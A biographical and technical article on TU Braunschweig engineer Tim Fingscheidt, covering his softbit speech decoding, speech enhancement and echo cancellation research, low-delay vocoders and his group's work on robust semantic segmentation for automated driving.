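# Tim Fingscheidt: from speech signal processing to safe perception for automated driving

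## Education, industry posts and professorship

Tim Fingscheidt (born 1966) is a German electrical engineer and a professor at Technische Universität Braunschweig, where he heads the Signal Processing and Machine Learning Group of the Institute for Communications Technology (Institut für Nachrichtentechnik, IfN). He became known for his work on mobile phone speech, which included transmitting it over poor radio links, removing noise and echo, and measuring how good the result sounds. His group later also began working on machine learning for the cameras of automated vehicles. Much of that work concerns reliability, for instance how well a system trained to recognise roads and pedestrians performs on images unlike those it was trained on. Before he came to Braunschweig, he spent about eight years in industrial research and development.

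### From Aachen to Braunschweig

Fingscheidt studied electrical engineering at RWTH Aachen University from 1987 to 1993 and received his diploma with distinction. He then worked as a research assistant at the university's Institute of Communication Systems and Data Processing until 1998, when he completed his doctorate, also with distinction. His curriculum vitae, published by TU Braunschweig, lists his subjects in those years as source and channel coding, speech processing, and error concealment after mobile transmission.

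A digital mobile phone uses a speech codec, which turns speech into a few parameters for transmission and rebuilds speech from them at the other end. The encoder typically cuts the signal into frames of a few hundredths of a second and describes each frame by numbers that roughly represent the shape of the speaker's vocal tract and the sound that excites it. This step, called source coding, greatly reduces the amount of data, but it makes each remaining bit more important, and a single wrong one can produce an audible crack. Channel coding therefore adds some redundancy in a controlled form, so that the receiver can find and correct bits that the radio link has flipped.

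On a bad link, some bit errors remain after channel decoding. *Softbit Speech Decoding* (Fingscheidt and Vary, 2001) defines error concealment as reducing the subjective effects of these errors. Its method works with any standard codec and leaves the decoded speech bit-for-bit unchanged when the channel is free of errors.

By the time that paper appeared, Fingscheidt had left the university. In 1998 and 1999 he was a scientific consultant at AT&T Labs (Shannon Labs) in Florham Park, New Jersey, where he worked on joint speech and channel coding. This means designing the speech codec and the error protection as one system, rather than separately as in the textbook approach, so that the protection can go to the bits whose loss a listener would notice most.

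In 1999 he moved to Munich to join the mobile phone business of Siemens, where he worked until 2005, by the end as head of the research and development team for digital speech and audio processing. He spent his last year or so at the company, from 2005 to 2006, leading the "Speech Technologies" competence field at Siemens Corporate Technology, its central research arm. Up to then, every post in his curriculum vitae involved speech, and none involved images or vehicles.

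Since 2006 he has been a professor at TU Braunschweig and head of the IfN department now called "Signal Processing and Machine Learning".

### The group in Braunschweig

The group's page at TU Braunschweig divides its research into speech, vision and predictive maintenance. The speech work starts from a common problem with calls made from a street or a car, where the microphone picks up traffic along with the voice. In hands-free use it also picks up the loudspeaker, so the person at the other end hears an echo of their own words. Speech enhancement means removing this noise and echo while keeping the speech intact. Keeping the speech intact is the hard part, because a crude filter also removes some of the voice.

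The group now uses deep neural networks (DNNs) throughout the processing chain for this. A DNN is a many-layered function whose parameters are learned from data. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. In training, a procedure compares the final output with the desired one (for speech enhancement, the clean recording) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over a very large number of examples. An engineer chooses the layers and the measure of error, but nobody writes down the rule that the trained network uses to distinguish a voice from a passing lorry, which is mostly a quality concern in telephone calls but a safety concern in cars.

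The group also works on recognising speech and the emotion in it. Its partners are smartphone and hearing aid manufacturers and German public funders. TU Braunschweig's *Braunschweig’s telecommunications technology wins three awards* (2023) also lists teleconferencing systems and research on better reading support for children.

The group's vision research concerns environment perception, the part of an automated vehicle that turns sensor data into a description of its surroundings. The data come from cameras and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. One task is to estimate the depth of a scene from a single camera. Another, central to most of the group's publications on driving, is semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The group trains single networks to do both tasks at once, reasoning that what a network learns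 about the scene for one task can help with the other.

The usual score for semantic segmentation is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one class, take the pixels that the network has labelled correctly (true positives, TP), those it has wrongly added to the class (false positives, FP) and those of the class that it has missed (false negatives, FN). The score for the class is the number of correct pixels divided by all three together, and the mIoU is the average over all S classes:

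$$\text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{TP_s}{TP_s+FP_s+FN_s}$$

If a network labels 80 pixels of a car correctly, labels 10 road pixels as car and misses 10 car pixels, its score for "car" is 80/(80+10+10) = 0.8. A perfect score is 1.

The mIoU can reveal failures that the share of correct pixels hides. If pedestrians fill one percent of the pixels in a set of images, a network that labels everything "not pedestrian" is right for 99 percent of the pixels but useless. Its score is 0.99 for "not pedestrian" and 0 for "pedestrian", so its mIoU is just under 0.5. But the mIoU counts all pixels within a class equally, so ten missed pixels along the outline of a nearby pedestrian lower the score as much as ten that make up the whole of a distant one. A high mIoU is therefore evidence that a network segments well on average over the test images, but weaker evidence that it segments any particular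 person on the road well.

Most of the group's listed interests in this field concern ways such a network can fail. They include adversarial attacks (small, deliberately computed changes to an image that make a network err) and defences against them, domain adaptation (adjusting a network to images from, say, another camera or city) and the detection of corner cases, the rare or unexpected situations that a perception system may handle badly. The group also lists learned compression of images and video. Much of the work belongs to three national projects, which the group calls AI Validation, AI Delta Learning and AI Data Tooling in English. Each has a budget of up to 20 million euros and involves companies and many other universities.

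Predictive maintenance, the third field, uses sensor data to detect when a machine or process is drifting towards a fault. The group's example comes from car production, where a laser melts filler metal to join parts of the body. A system that monitors the seam as it forms can assess its quality and, if necessary, adjust the settings during the process. The data may come from cameras, microphones or other sensors, and the methods are mostly those the group already uses for speech and vision.

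Fingscheidt also leads the university's Deep Learning Lab, which began with funding from the German research ministry. Once a year, students compete there in teams on a machine learning problem. One challenge was to find the faces in a picture and estimate each person's age and gender. Companies sponsor the lab and meet possible recruits. He is also involved in KI4All, a project for AI courses across faculties and universities.

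### Honours and offices

Fingscheidt's first honours, both from Aachen, were the Springorum Prize in 1994, the year after his diploma, and the Borchers Medal in 1999, the year after his doctorate. He also received the advancement prize of the Mannesmann (now Vodafone) Mobile Communications Foundation in 1999. In 2014 he and two of his research assistants shared a technology transfer award from the chamber of industry and commerce.

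Fingscheidt's curriculum vitae lists the prize of the Information Technology Society (Informationstechnische Gesellschaft, ITG), part of the German electrical engineering association VDE, for 2002, 2016 and 2020. The society has awarded the prize for publications since 1956 and judges them on originality, treatment of the subject, presentation and importance, according to the call for entries by VDE (2024). Each prize is worth 3,000 euros.

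The curriculum vitae does not name the winning papers, though it marks Fingscheidt as a coauthor for 2016 and 2020. The 2016 entry does not match the announcement by VDE (2016), which lists four winning publications, on piezoelectric ceramics, secure communication, car radar and fibre optics. He is not an author of any of them. Perhaps the university and the society count the years differently.

Fingscheidt has also won awards for his vision work. In 2019, 2020 and 2021 he received best paper awards at workshops of the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), one of the leading conferences in its field. Workshops are smaller meetings on special topics held alongside the main conference, and their prizes are more modest than the conference's own. Still, three in consecutive years is a good record for a group whose head came from speech processing. The 2020 award is probably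 the one TU Braunschweig announced that July for a paper by Andreas Bär, Marvin Klingner and Fingscheidt.

He has also done unpaid work for his field. From 2008 to 2010 he was an associate editor of the main audio, speech and language processing journal of the IEEE, the largest international association of electrical engineers. He also served two terms (2012–2014 and 2016–2018) as an elected member of the IEEE's technical committee on speech and language processing. He has contributed to international standards for testing hands-free systems in cars since 2007, and has been a local liaison officer of EURASIP, the European signal processing association, since 2008.

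He was speaker of the ITG's speech communication committee from 2015 to 2023, when he became speaker of the society's whole audio technology branch. That autumn he was elected to the ITG board for the 2024–2026 term as one of three university representatives.

The ITG made him a Fellow in November 2023, citing his achievements in robust speech transmission and speech enhancement. VDE's *Richtlinie ITG-Fellow* (2024), the guideline for the award, describes it as an honour for outstanding achievement over many years and counts industrial practice, standardisation and work for the society alongside science. Fingscheidt told TU Braunschweig that only one in a thousand eligible members can hold the title, and suggested that the use of his group's algorithms in millions of smartphones had perhaps helped. In 2024 the Braunschweigische Wissenschaftliche Gesellschaft, a learned society in the city,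 elected him a regular member.

On 1 January 2025 he became a Fellow of the IEEE, a grade that the association confers each year on at most one in a thousand of its voting members. The citation, in the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *56 SPS Members Elevated to Fellow!* (2025), reads "for contributions to speech enhancement systems and their evaluation". It does not mention driving or computer vision. The same list honours Pin-Yu Chen for contributions to machine learning robustness and AI safety, so the IEEE does recognise such work, but both societies singled out Fingscheidt's work on speech. TU Braunschweig's *Professor Tim Fingscheidt elected IEEE Fellow* (2024) attributes his election to his research on the hands-free systems in many millions of smartphones and his part in the international standards and metrics for measuring speech quality.

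## Speech transmission, enhancement and quality measurement

### Softbit speech decoding

A conventional mobile receiver decides whether each incoming bit is a 0 or a 1, and discards the information about how close the decision was. In his 1998 doctoral thesis, written under Peter Vary in Aachen, Fingscheidt worked out how a speech decoder can use this information. The method is named after the soft bit, a received bit together with a measure of its reliability.

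The standard protection is much cruder. A bad frame indicator marks each frame of speech as good or bad, and the decoder fills in bad frames from earlier ones. The decoder therefore replaces a whole frame even if only a few unimportant bits are wrong, and accepts a frame marked good even if many of its bits are wrong, as Han (2016) points out in *Contributions to Improved Hard- and Soft-Decision Decoding in Speech and Audio Codecs*, a Braunschweig thesis that Fingscheidt supervised.

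In softbit decoding, the channel decoder delivers a number L for each bit, called the log-likelihood ratio. Its sign gives the more likely value of the bit, and its size shows how sure that value is. The probability that the bit is wrong is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{|L|}}$$

so L = 0 amounts to a coin toss (p = 0.5), while |L| = 2.2 means about one error in ten.

A codec parameter usually takes several bits. With M bits it has 2^M possible values, and for each value the decoder calculates how probable the received bits would be if that value had been sent. It multiplies a factor of 1 − p for every bit that matches and p for every bit that does not, where p is the bit error probability.

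The decoder also uses knowledge about speech. Codecs leave some regularity in their parameters, so the value in one frame is a clue to the value in the next. Engineers run a large speech database through the encoder beforehand and count how often each value follows each other value. Fingscheidt and Vary combine these frequencies with the received bits in a recursion, which Han quotes from their 2001 paper:

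$$P(x_t^{(i)}\mid\hat x_t,\hat x_{t-1},\dots)=C\cdot P(\hat x_t\mid x_t^{(i)})\cdot\sum_j P(x_t^{(i)}\mid x_{t-1}^{(j)})\;P(x_{t-1}^{(j)}\mid\hat x_{t-1},\hat x_{t-2},\dots)$$

Here $x_t^{(i)}$ is the i-th bit pattern that the transmitter may have sent in frame t, and $\hat x_t$ is the pattern that arrived. The first probability on the right comes from the soft bits, and the sum is the prediction from the previous frame. Its last factor is simply the result of the same calculation one frame earlier. C scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The decoder then outputs the mean of all possible values $v^{(i)}$, weighted by their probabilities:

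$$\hat v_t=\sum_i v^{(i)}\,P(x_t^{(i)}\mid\hat x_t,\hat x_{t-1},\dots)$$

Of all possible outputs, this one has the smallest expected squared error.

Suppose a parameter can take the values −3, −1, 1 and 3, which the transmitter codes as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The receiver gets 10, with error probabilities of 0.4 for the first bit and 0.1 for the second. Hard decoding looks up 10 and outputs 1. The softbit decoder considers all four values. If the transmitter sent −3 (00), only the first bit flipped, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

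| Value | Bits | Probability from the soft bits alone | Prior from the previous frame | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 00 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| −1 | 01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The weighted mean is −0.40 when calculated from the soft bits alone. The first bit determines the sign, and here it is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so an output near zero is safer. The weighted mean has an expected squared error of 4.2, compared with 6.2 for the hard decision. If the previous frame gives the prior probabilities in the table, the mean moves to about −1.84 and its expected squared error falls to 3.3, while that of the hard decision rises to 11.4.

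When the link fails completely, every bit has an error probability of 0.5, so the received bits carry no information. The output then drifts to the parameter's long-run average. If that average is zero, the speech fades out instead of crackling, without a separate muting rule.

Averaging does not suit every parameter, though. If pitch periods of 40 and 80 samples are about equally probable, their mean of 60 would give the voice a pitch it almost certainly did not have. Fingscheidt and Vary therefore use the most probable pitch value, the maximum a posteriori estimate. This estimate can still differ from the hard decision, as in the earlier example, where it is −3 once the decoder takes the previous frame into account.

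### Measured gains and limits

In simulations for their 2001 paper, Fingscheidt and Vary applied the method to plain digitised speech samples (PCM) on a channel with steady random noise, to a codec that transmits prediction errors (ADPCM) on a fading channel, and to the GSM full-rate codec on a GSM link. They found significantly better speech quality and the same gradual muting on very bad links.

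In their 1997 conference paper *Robust Speech Decoding*, Fingscheidt and Vary tested the simplest of these cases. They sent PCM speech over a noisy channel without channel coding and measured the signal-to-noise ratio of the decoded speech. Soft bits alone improved this ratio by only 1 to 2 dB. Taking into account how often each value occurs raised the gain to as much as 10 dB, and taking into account the previous value raised it to 15 dB. A variant that predicts each sample from the previous ten raised the gain to 17 dB, with about a sixteenth of the computation for 8-bit values. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the regularity of speech. PCM is a favourable case because neighbouring samples are very similar, while a modern codec leaves much less regularity for the decoder to exploit.

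The GSM standard does not prescribe error concealment bit for bit, so a manufacturer can use the method in its phones without changing the transmitter. Fingscheidt and Scheufen (1997) therefore adapted it to GSM in *Robust GSM Speech Decoding Using the Channel Decoder's Soft Output*. In *Robust Speech Decoding*, Fingscheidt, Vary and Andonegui (1998) asked whether error concealment could be better than error correction. They argued that error protection is unnecessary on a clear channel and reduces speech quality there.

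Han's thesis extends softbit decoding to later codecs. Han also calculated how much a decoder can gain from a parameter's past values, using a random parameter whose successive values have a correlation of 0.9. At 3 bits per value, the previous value makes about 1.03 of the 3 bits redundant. Also using the value before that adds less than 0.01 bit of redundancy but increases the decoder's table from 64 entries to 512.

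In *Improved AMR Wideband Error Concealment for Mobile Communications* (2013), Han, Pflug and Fingscheidt built the method into a real codec, AMR Wideband, which is used for "HD Voice" calls. They gathered their statistics from 1,926 recordings in 20 languages and tested the method on 96 British English recordings that they had kept out of the training data. They measured quality with PESQ, a standard program that compares decoded speech with the original and predicts the mean opinion score (MOS), the average rating listeners would give on a scale from 1 to 5.

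When noise disturbed every tenth frame, softbit decoding scored up to 0.6 points higher than the standard concealment, even with the bad frame indicator at its best setting for each noise level. When noise disturbed five consecutive frames in every ten, the gain was only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Han and colleagues suspect that a run of bad frames pulls the estimates towards their averages, so the previous frame no longer helps much. Informal listening supported the scores, but there was no formal listening test.

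The method also leaves out the pulse pattern that a code-excited codec such as AMR uses to describe the fine structure of the sound. This pattern takes up 140 of the 244 bits in a frame of the narrowband AMR codec at 12.2 kbit/s. Han and colleagues left it to hard decoding because it has too many bits for the decoder to go through every possibility and is so close to random that past frames would be of little use.

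The method is also limited in packet networks, because a packet that never arrives provides no soft bits. Han concedes that the method may need changes in that case. Research on newer codecs such as EVS concentrates on lost frames, but Han and colleagues argue that even in packet-switched mobile networks, a frame with a few wrong bits may still reach the speech decoder, which can use it.

Han also applied soft decoding to HE-AAC, a codec for music streaming and digital radio, and reported a large improvement in listening tests. This was harder because HE-AAC's codes vary in length, so the decoder must also work out where each one begins. For two ADPCM codecs used in cordless and internet telephony, Han developed a decoder that adjusts its table of output values as the signal changes. It improved speech quality even on error-free links.

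### Removing noise and measuring the result

Most noise reduction methods cut the microphone signal into short frames, split each frame into frequencies and multiply each frequency by a factor, typically between 0 and 1. These factors form a mask, which should be close to 1 where speech dominates and close to 0 where noise does. In *Components Loss for Neural Networks*, Xu, Elshamy and colleagues (2019) studied deep neural networks (DNNs) that produce such masks. They describe the classical method as estimating the noise power and the signal-to-noise ratio, then calculating the mask with a fixed formula. A DNN instead learns from examples how to produce the mask.

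If training rewards only closeness to the clean recording, the network may remove more noise but damage the voice, or preserve the voice but leave more noise, and the engineer has little control over the balance. Xu and colleagues therefore split the training error into components. Because the training signals are artificial mixtures, they can apply the mask to the speech and the noise separately. One part of the error then measures damage to the speech, another the amount of remaining noise, and a third how natural that noise sounds. The third matters because crude masks leave short, wandering tones, known as musical noise, which can be more annoying than a steady hum. Yu and Fingscheidt (2011) had already dealt with such distortion in *A Figure of Merit for Instrumental Optimization of Noise Reduction Algorithms*, where they looked for a way to tune noise reduction by calculation.

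A car maker testing a finished hands-free system has no access to the mask the system applies. It can play known speech, noise and echo into the system, but gets back a single mixed signal. Testing with each sound on its own would not help much, since an adaptive system behaves differently when there is nothing to remove. In *Quality assessment of speech enhancement systems*, Fingscheidt and Suhadi (2007) proposed a way to separate the system's output into speech, residual noise and residual echo, so that a tester can judge each independently. This is especially useful during double talk, when both people speak at once and the echo overlaps with the voice that the system should preserve.

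The method became an assessment option in P.1100, the recommendation for hands-free calls in motor vehicles from the International Telecommunication Union's standardisation sector (ITU-T). Fingscheidt and Suhadi presented a tool for it in *An Instrumental Speech Enhancement System Quality Assessment Option* at a conference in April 2009. The companion to P.1100, P.1110, covers wideband systems. Steinert, Suhadi and Fingscheidt collaborated with Siemens on *A Comparison of Instrumental Measures for Wideband Speech Quality Assessment*, which extended the separation to wideband speech and used it on two hands-free systems. They also submitted this work to the ITU-T focus group on car communication.

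Traditional telephone speech stops at about 3,400 Hz, so it sounds dull and "s" and "f" are hard to tell apart. Artificial bandwidth extension estimates the missing high frequencies at the receiver. Since languages use different sounds, a method that works well in one may do worse in another, and checking this requires listeners. In 2016 Fingscheidt and 16 coauthors, including Vary, published a listening test of six such methods in English, Chinese, German and Korean, according to *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Tim Fingscheidt*, RWTH Aachen's list of his publications with colleagues there. In 2013 he coauthored a paper on predicting the quality of bandwidth extension without listeners.

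### Neural Kalman filters against echo

To cancel an echo, a hands-free system estimates how the room changes the sound on its way from the loudspeaker to the microphone. It uses this estimate of the echo path to calculate the echo, then subtracts the result from the microphone signal. If something is left over, the estimate may be wrong because someone has moved, in which case the system should correct it quickly. But the remainder may also be the voice of the person in the room, and a quick correction would then spoil a good estimate.

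A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, weighs these two explanations against each other. Seidel, Enzner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Kalman Filters for Acoustic Echo Cancellation*, write the correction as

$$\hat{\mathbf h}^{+}=\hat{\mathbf h}+\mathbf k\,e,\qquad \mathbf k=\frac{\mathbf P\,\mathbf x}{\mathbf x^{T}\mathbf P\,\mathbf x+\sigma^2}$$

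where **h** is the echo path, *e* the remaining signal and **x** the recent loudspeaker signal. **P** expresses how uncertain the current estimate is, and σ² is the power of the local voice and noise. The gain **k** grows with the uncertainty and shrinks when someone in the room speaks. The difficulty is that nobody knows **P** and σ² exactly, and that the filter treats the loudspeaker as free of distortion, which small loudspeakers are not.

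Seidel and colleagues from Braunschweig, Oldenburg and the headset maker GN compared four published ways of adding DNNs to the echo-cancelling filter. Two use a small network to calculate the gain. A third keeps the conventional gain formula but uses networks to estimate how quickly the filter should discount its old estimate of the echo path, to refine each new estimate and to model loudspeaker distortion. The fourth combines a learned gain with a distortion model. For a fair comparison, the team retrained all four on the same 9,500 ten-second recordings, including simulated loudspeaker distortion, and gave them the same delay. They conclude that neural variants can adapt faster and cancel more echo than the plain filter. Some even preserve the local voice better during double talk, the plain filter's great strength.

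They also object to two of the designs because both derive their distortion model from the microphone signal. A short calculation shows that the whole system can then amount to a mask on that signal. Masks often suppress echo more thoroughly, but they damage the voice more. In the extreme case, training could bypass the Kalman filter altogether.

A related problem arises in meetings where each participant wears a microphone that also picks up the other speakers. Patrick Meyer dealt with this crosstalk in a thesis under Fingscheidt, summarised in ITG's speech communication newsletter, *Voice Message* (2025).

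### The URGENT challenges

Researchers often train and test speech enhancement on a narrow range of noises and recordings, so good results may not carry over to other conditions. To counter this, *URGENT Challenge* (Zhang, Scheibler and colleagues, 2024) presents a competition in which one system must handle many kinds of distortion. Fingscheidt and members of his group are among the organisers, alongside researchers from Carnegie Mellon, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Waseda universities and from Meta.

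Zhang, Saijo and colleagues (2025) reviewed the first round in *Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge*. They found that some supposedly high-quality speech collections contain noise or cover a smaller frequency range than their sampling rate implies. A network trained on these collections learns to treat such flaws as part of clean speech. They also found that no system dealt well with the hardest conditions, such as overlapping voices or strong reverberation, and that matching human judgement requires a combination of quality measures.

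*Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on the second round, which added more languages and noisy training data and drew 32 submissions. The winner used a discriminative model, which estimates the clean signal directly from the noisy one. Most of the other strong entries combined a discriminative model with a generative one, which creates plausible speech to fit the input. Generative models can fill in speech that the noise has destroyed, but they can also fill in the wrong sounds.

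The organisers added a second track for the 2026 round, in which teams predict the quality of enhanced speech. *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 teams registered and 29 submitted valid entries.

### A vocoder fast enough for conversation

A vocoder turns a compact description of speech back into sound. Neural vocoders often start from a Mel spectrogram, which records how much energy the speech has in each frequency band over time. The bands are spaced roughly the way the ear resolves frequencies. The spectrogram leaves out the phase, the exact timing of the waves, so the vocoder has to reconstruct it. Many of the best vocoders process a whole utterance at once, so they can't be used for phone calls.

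*Non-Causal to Causal SSL-Supported Transfer Learning* (2024), by Renzheng Shi, Andreas Bär, Fingscheidt and others, changed the vocoder BigVGAN so that it needed no future input, which lowered the quality. The team then used the original as a teacher for the faster version to recover some of the loss.

A year later, Shi and Fingscheidt (2025), in *A Very-Low Delay High-Performance Speech Vocoder Based on the Encodec Speech Decoder*, started instead from Encodec, a neural codec that already works with little delay. They adapted its decoder to Mel spectrograms, changed parts of its structure and trained it with BigVGAN's procedure. The resulting vocoder has an algorithmic delay of 20 ms, excluding computing time. Listeners gave it a MOS of 4.05, against 4.07 for the original recordings, according to the paper's demonstration page. BigVGAN scored 4.01 with the whole utterance available, and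 3.99 in a modified version with 32 ms of delay. These differences are small, so the main achievement is matching both versions of BigVGAN at a shorter delay. The paper won a best paper award at the conference where they presented it, as ITG's *Voice Message* (2025) reported that October.

Shi, Welker and colleagues (2026) developed the successor, *EffVOC*, with the University of Hamburg. It can also work from the full amplitude spectrum and produce speech at a 48 kHz sampling rate. Two convolutional layers process the input, two recurrent layers capture the longer context, and four stages then raise the time resolution step by step to that of the waveform. Each frame covers 20 ms, and a new one starts every 5 ms.

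Shi and colleagues trained the EffVOC vocoder on 93 English speakers and tested it on eight others. At 16 kHz, listeners rated its output 4.17 from amplitude spectra and 4.15 from Mel spectrograms, and they rated the original recordings 4.20. MelFlow, a competing low-delay vocoder from Hamburg, scored 3.95 from Mel spectrograms. MelFlow's real-time version scored 3.94 and needed more than a hundred times as much computation as a version of EffVOC with 6.6 million parameters.

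A version with 1.7 million parameters scored 4.12, the same as one with 26 million. The score fell to 3.46 only at half a million parameters. All versions ran faster than real time, but they ran on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor far more powerful than anything in a phone or headset.

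## The move to camera perception for automated driving

### From speech codecs to street scenes

By 2018, Fingscheidt's group at TU Braunschweig was also working on images from cars. That year a master's student adapted a segmentation network to unfamiliar street scenes for a thesis, and a project with Volkswagen on compressing camera images was already under way. Four papers on segmentation followed in 2019, two at a CVPR workshop in California and two at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium. In the 2019 edition of its annual report, *Abteilung Signalverarbeitung und Machine Learning*, the group said its vision work was still expanding thanks to its many AI projects.

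The group's knowledge of speech codecs suited it to work on image compression. Jonas Löhdefink studied how to send images between a car's control units at low bitrates. He used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. At low bitrates this approach outperformed established image codecs such as JPEG2000. The subtitle of his paper, "Higher Peak SNR Does Not Mean Better Semantic Segmentation", gives its main finding. An image that is closer to the original pixel by pixel may still be worse for the network that interprets it. Löhdefink also tried vector quantisation, an old technique in speech coding that replaces a group of values with the closest entry in a codebook. It cut the bitrate to about a tenth of what the unquantised values needed, with almost the same image quality.

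Volkswagen, based in nearby Wolfsburg, became the group's main partner in vision. It commissioned work on compression, corner cases and defences against adversarial attacks, and brought in the IfN as a subcontractor on two national projects, KI Absicherung and KI Delta Learning. A two-year grant from the research ministry supported the Deep Learning Lab, whose second round in 2019 had 30 students. The ministry also funded a concept for a national data platform for automated driving, to which the IfN contributed methods for selecting and compressing video.

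The 2020 edition of TU Braunschweig's *Abteilung Signalverarbeitung und Machine Learning* describes the IfN's tasks in the next two national projects. In KI Delta Learning, the group looked for ways for networks to keep learning in moving vehicles without losing what they had already learned. It also studied how to train networks on synthetic images so that they work on real ones. KI Data Tooling, which began in April 2020 with 17 partners, was to build a "data factory" that supplies real and synthetic data from cameras, LiDAR, radar and maps. For this project, the IfN worked on learned image compression and on finding corner cases in large recordings. The economics ministry funded both projects for three years.

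The group continued its speech research throughout. At the end of the 2019 reporting year, seven of its 13 researchers worked on speech and five on vision. In 2020 the group and the chip company Goodix entered a Microsoft noise suppression challenge that drew 28 submissions. Listeners ranked their system third among those that ran in real time and joint second among the others. The group also returned to soft decoding, the subject of Fingscheidt's doctorate, and built it into a wireless microphone system, using the signal level to estimate how reliable the bits were.

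### Researchers and partners

Andreas Bär, who names Fingscheidt as his doctoral supervisor on his own page, worked at the IfN from February 2019 to June 2024. His thesis is on semantic segmentation, particularly its robustness to unfamiliar or manipulated images and ways to predict a network's performance. In 2023 he interned for four months at Google DeepMind in Amsterdam, where he studied how to adapt large pretrained vision networks to new tasks with few examples. The resulting paper appeared at the main CVPR conference in 2024.

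Marvin Klingner joined in March 2019 and specialised in estimating depth from a single camera. His networks can learn this from ordinary unlabelled video, because one frame can be calculated from the next if the distances are correct. Moving cars and pedestrians cause errors in that calculation. In 2020 he and his colleagues found a new way to handle them and combined depth estimation with segmentation. This work was the group's first paper at the European Conference on Computer Vision and achieved the best result at the time on a standard depth benchmark.

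Jan-Aike Termöhlen, who apparently published as Jan-Aike Bolte in 2019, worked on domain adaptation and corner cases. Jasmin Breitenstein arrived in October 2019 and took over much of the corner-case research.

According to TU Braunschweig, Fingscheidt also supervised four doctoral researchers at Volkswagen: Antonia Breuer, Nikhil Kapoor, John Serin Varghese and Christopher Plachetka. Breuer and Termöhlen presented openDD, a Volkswagen dataset with 62 hours of drone recordings from seven roundabouts in Wolfsburg and the paths of more than 80,000 road users. Plachetka and Termöhlen compared 127 km of Hamburg streets with a detailed map about two years old. Almost nine percent of the road sections differed from the map, mostly because of temporary changes such as roadworks.

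In the thesis *Improving Robustness of Perception DNNs in Various Domains*, Kapoor (2025) tests two segmentation networks against image faults and deliberate attacks and proposes three ways to make them more robust. The thesis appeared in February 2025 in the institute's series, which Fingscheidt co-edits.

Varghese worked on inconsistency between video frames. A network that processes each image separately may recognise a cyclist in one frame and miss the same cyclist in the next, as Klingner explains in TU Braunschweig's *Consistency for image recognition of vehicles*. In 2020 Varghese and colleagues measured this inconsistency by shifting the first frame's segmentation according to the motion between the two frames, then comparing the result with the network's segmentation of the second. A year later they penalised inconsistencies during training. The finished network still works on single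 images, so the improvement adds no computing time in the car. This work won the group its 2021 CVPR workshop award.

### Adapting to unfamiliar images

A segmentation network usually gets worse when the camera, the city or the time of day changes. Labelling new images pixel by pixel is expensive, so the group looked for methods that don't need labels for them. In 2019, one such method won the group its first CVPR workshop award. Termöhlen and colleagues trained a network on labelled images from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities, and unlabelled images from KITTI, another driving dataset. The training pushed the network towards features that look alike in both datasets. The mIoU rose from 44.1 to 59.5 percent on KITTI and from 56.0 to 59.8 percent on Cityscapes.

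This method needs both sets of images at once, but a company that receives a trained network may not have the original training images, for privacy or storage reasons. *Unsupervised BatchNorm Adaptation (UBNA)* (Klingner, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2020) therefore adapts a trained network using only some new images.

Their method changes the batch normalisation layers, which many networks use to keep their internal values in a steady range. Each layer normalises a value f using a mean μ and a variance σ²:

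$$\hat f=\gamma\,\frac{f-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here γ and β are learned parameters, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. During training, the network keeps running averages of μ and σ² for each feature, and it uses these stored values after training. If the new images are darker, for example, their features may have different averages, which the stored values no longer match.

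UBNA runs small batches of new images through the network and measures the mean $\hat\mu$ of each feature. It then moves the stored mean part of the way towards the measured one:

$$\mu^{(\kappa)}=\left(1-\eta^{(\kappa)}\right)\mu^{(\kappa-1)}+\eta^{(\kappa)}\,\hat\mu^{(\kappa)},\qquad \eta^{(\kappa)}=\eta^{(0)}e^{-\alpha\kappa}$$

The variance follows the same rule. Here κ is the batch index, and η is the weight of the new batch. With a stored mean of 2.0, a new batch mean of 4.0 and a weight of 0.1, the updated mean is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 2.2. All other parameters stay the same, so the method needs no labels or retraining.

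The weight shrinks with every batch to preserve part of the old averages, because the rest of the network was trained with them. Klingner and colleagues start with a weight of 0.1, set α to 0.08 and stop after 50 batches of six images. If every batch in the example had a mean of 4.0, the stored mean would end at about 3.4. With a constant weight of 0.1, it would reach 3.99 and keep almost nothing of its original value.

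They tested the method on networks trained with images from the video game GTA-5, with the synthetic dataset SYNTHIA and with Cityscapes. A variant, UBNA+, adapts the early layers more strongly than the later ones. All scores in the table are mIoU percentages for the same type of network.

| Training images | New images | Before | UBNA | UBNA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA-5 | Cityscapes | 31.5 | 36.1 | 36.5 |
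| SYNTHIA | Cityscapes | 30.0 | 34.4 | 34.6 |
| Cityscapes | KITTI | 51.1 | 57.1 | 58.4 |

Keeping part of the old averages helped. An earlier method that replaces them completely reached only 34.7 percent in the first test and 31.2 percent in the second. UBNA also needs very little data. In the SYNTHIA test, UBNA+ reached 33.1 percent on average with a single new image and 34.3 percent with five. Consecutive frames from a video worked about as well, which matters for a car that has to adapt while driving. The network processed 23 images a second on a graphics card of the time, and the updates added almost no computation.

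However, some classes got worse even when the average improved. When Klingner and colleagues adapted the SYNTHIA network with UBNA, its mIoU went up and its score for roads rose from 49.4 to 72.3 percent, but its score for people fell from 53.5 to 45.4 percent, which would be a bad trade for a car.

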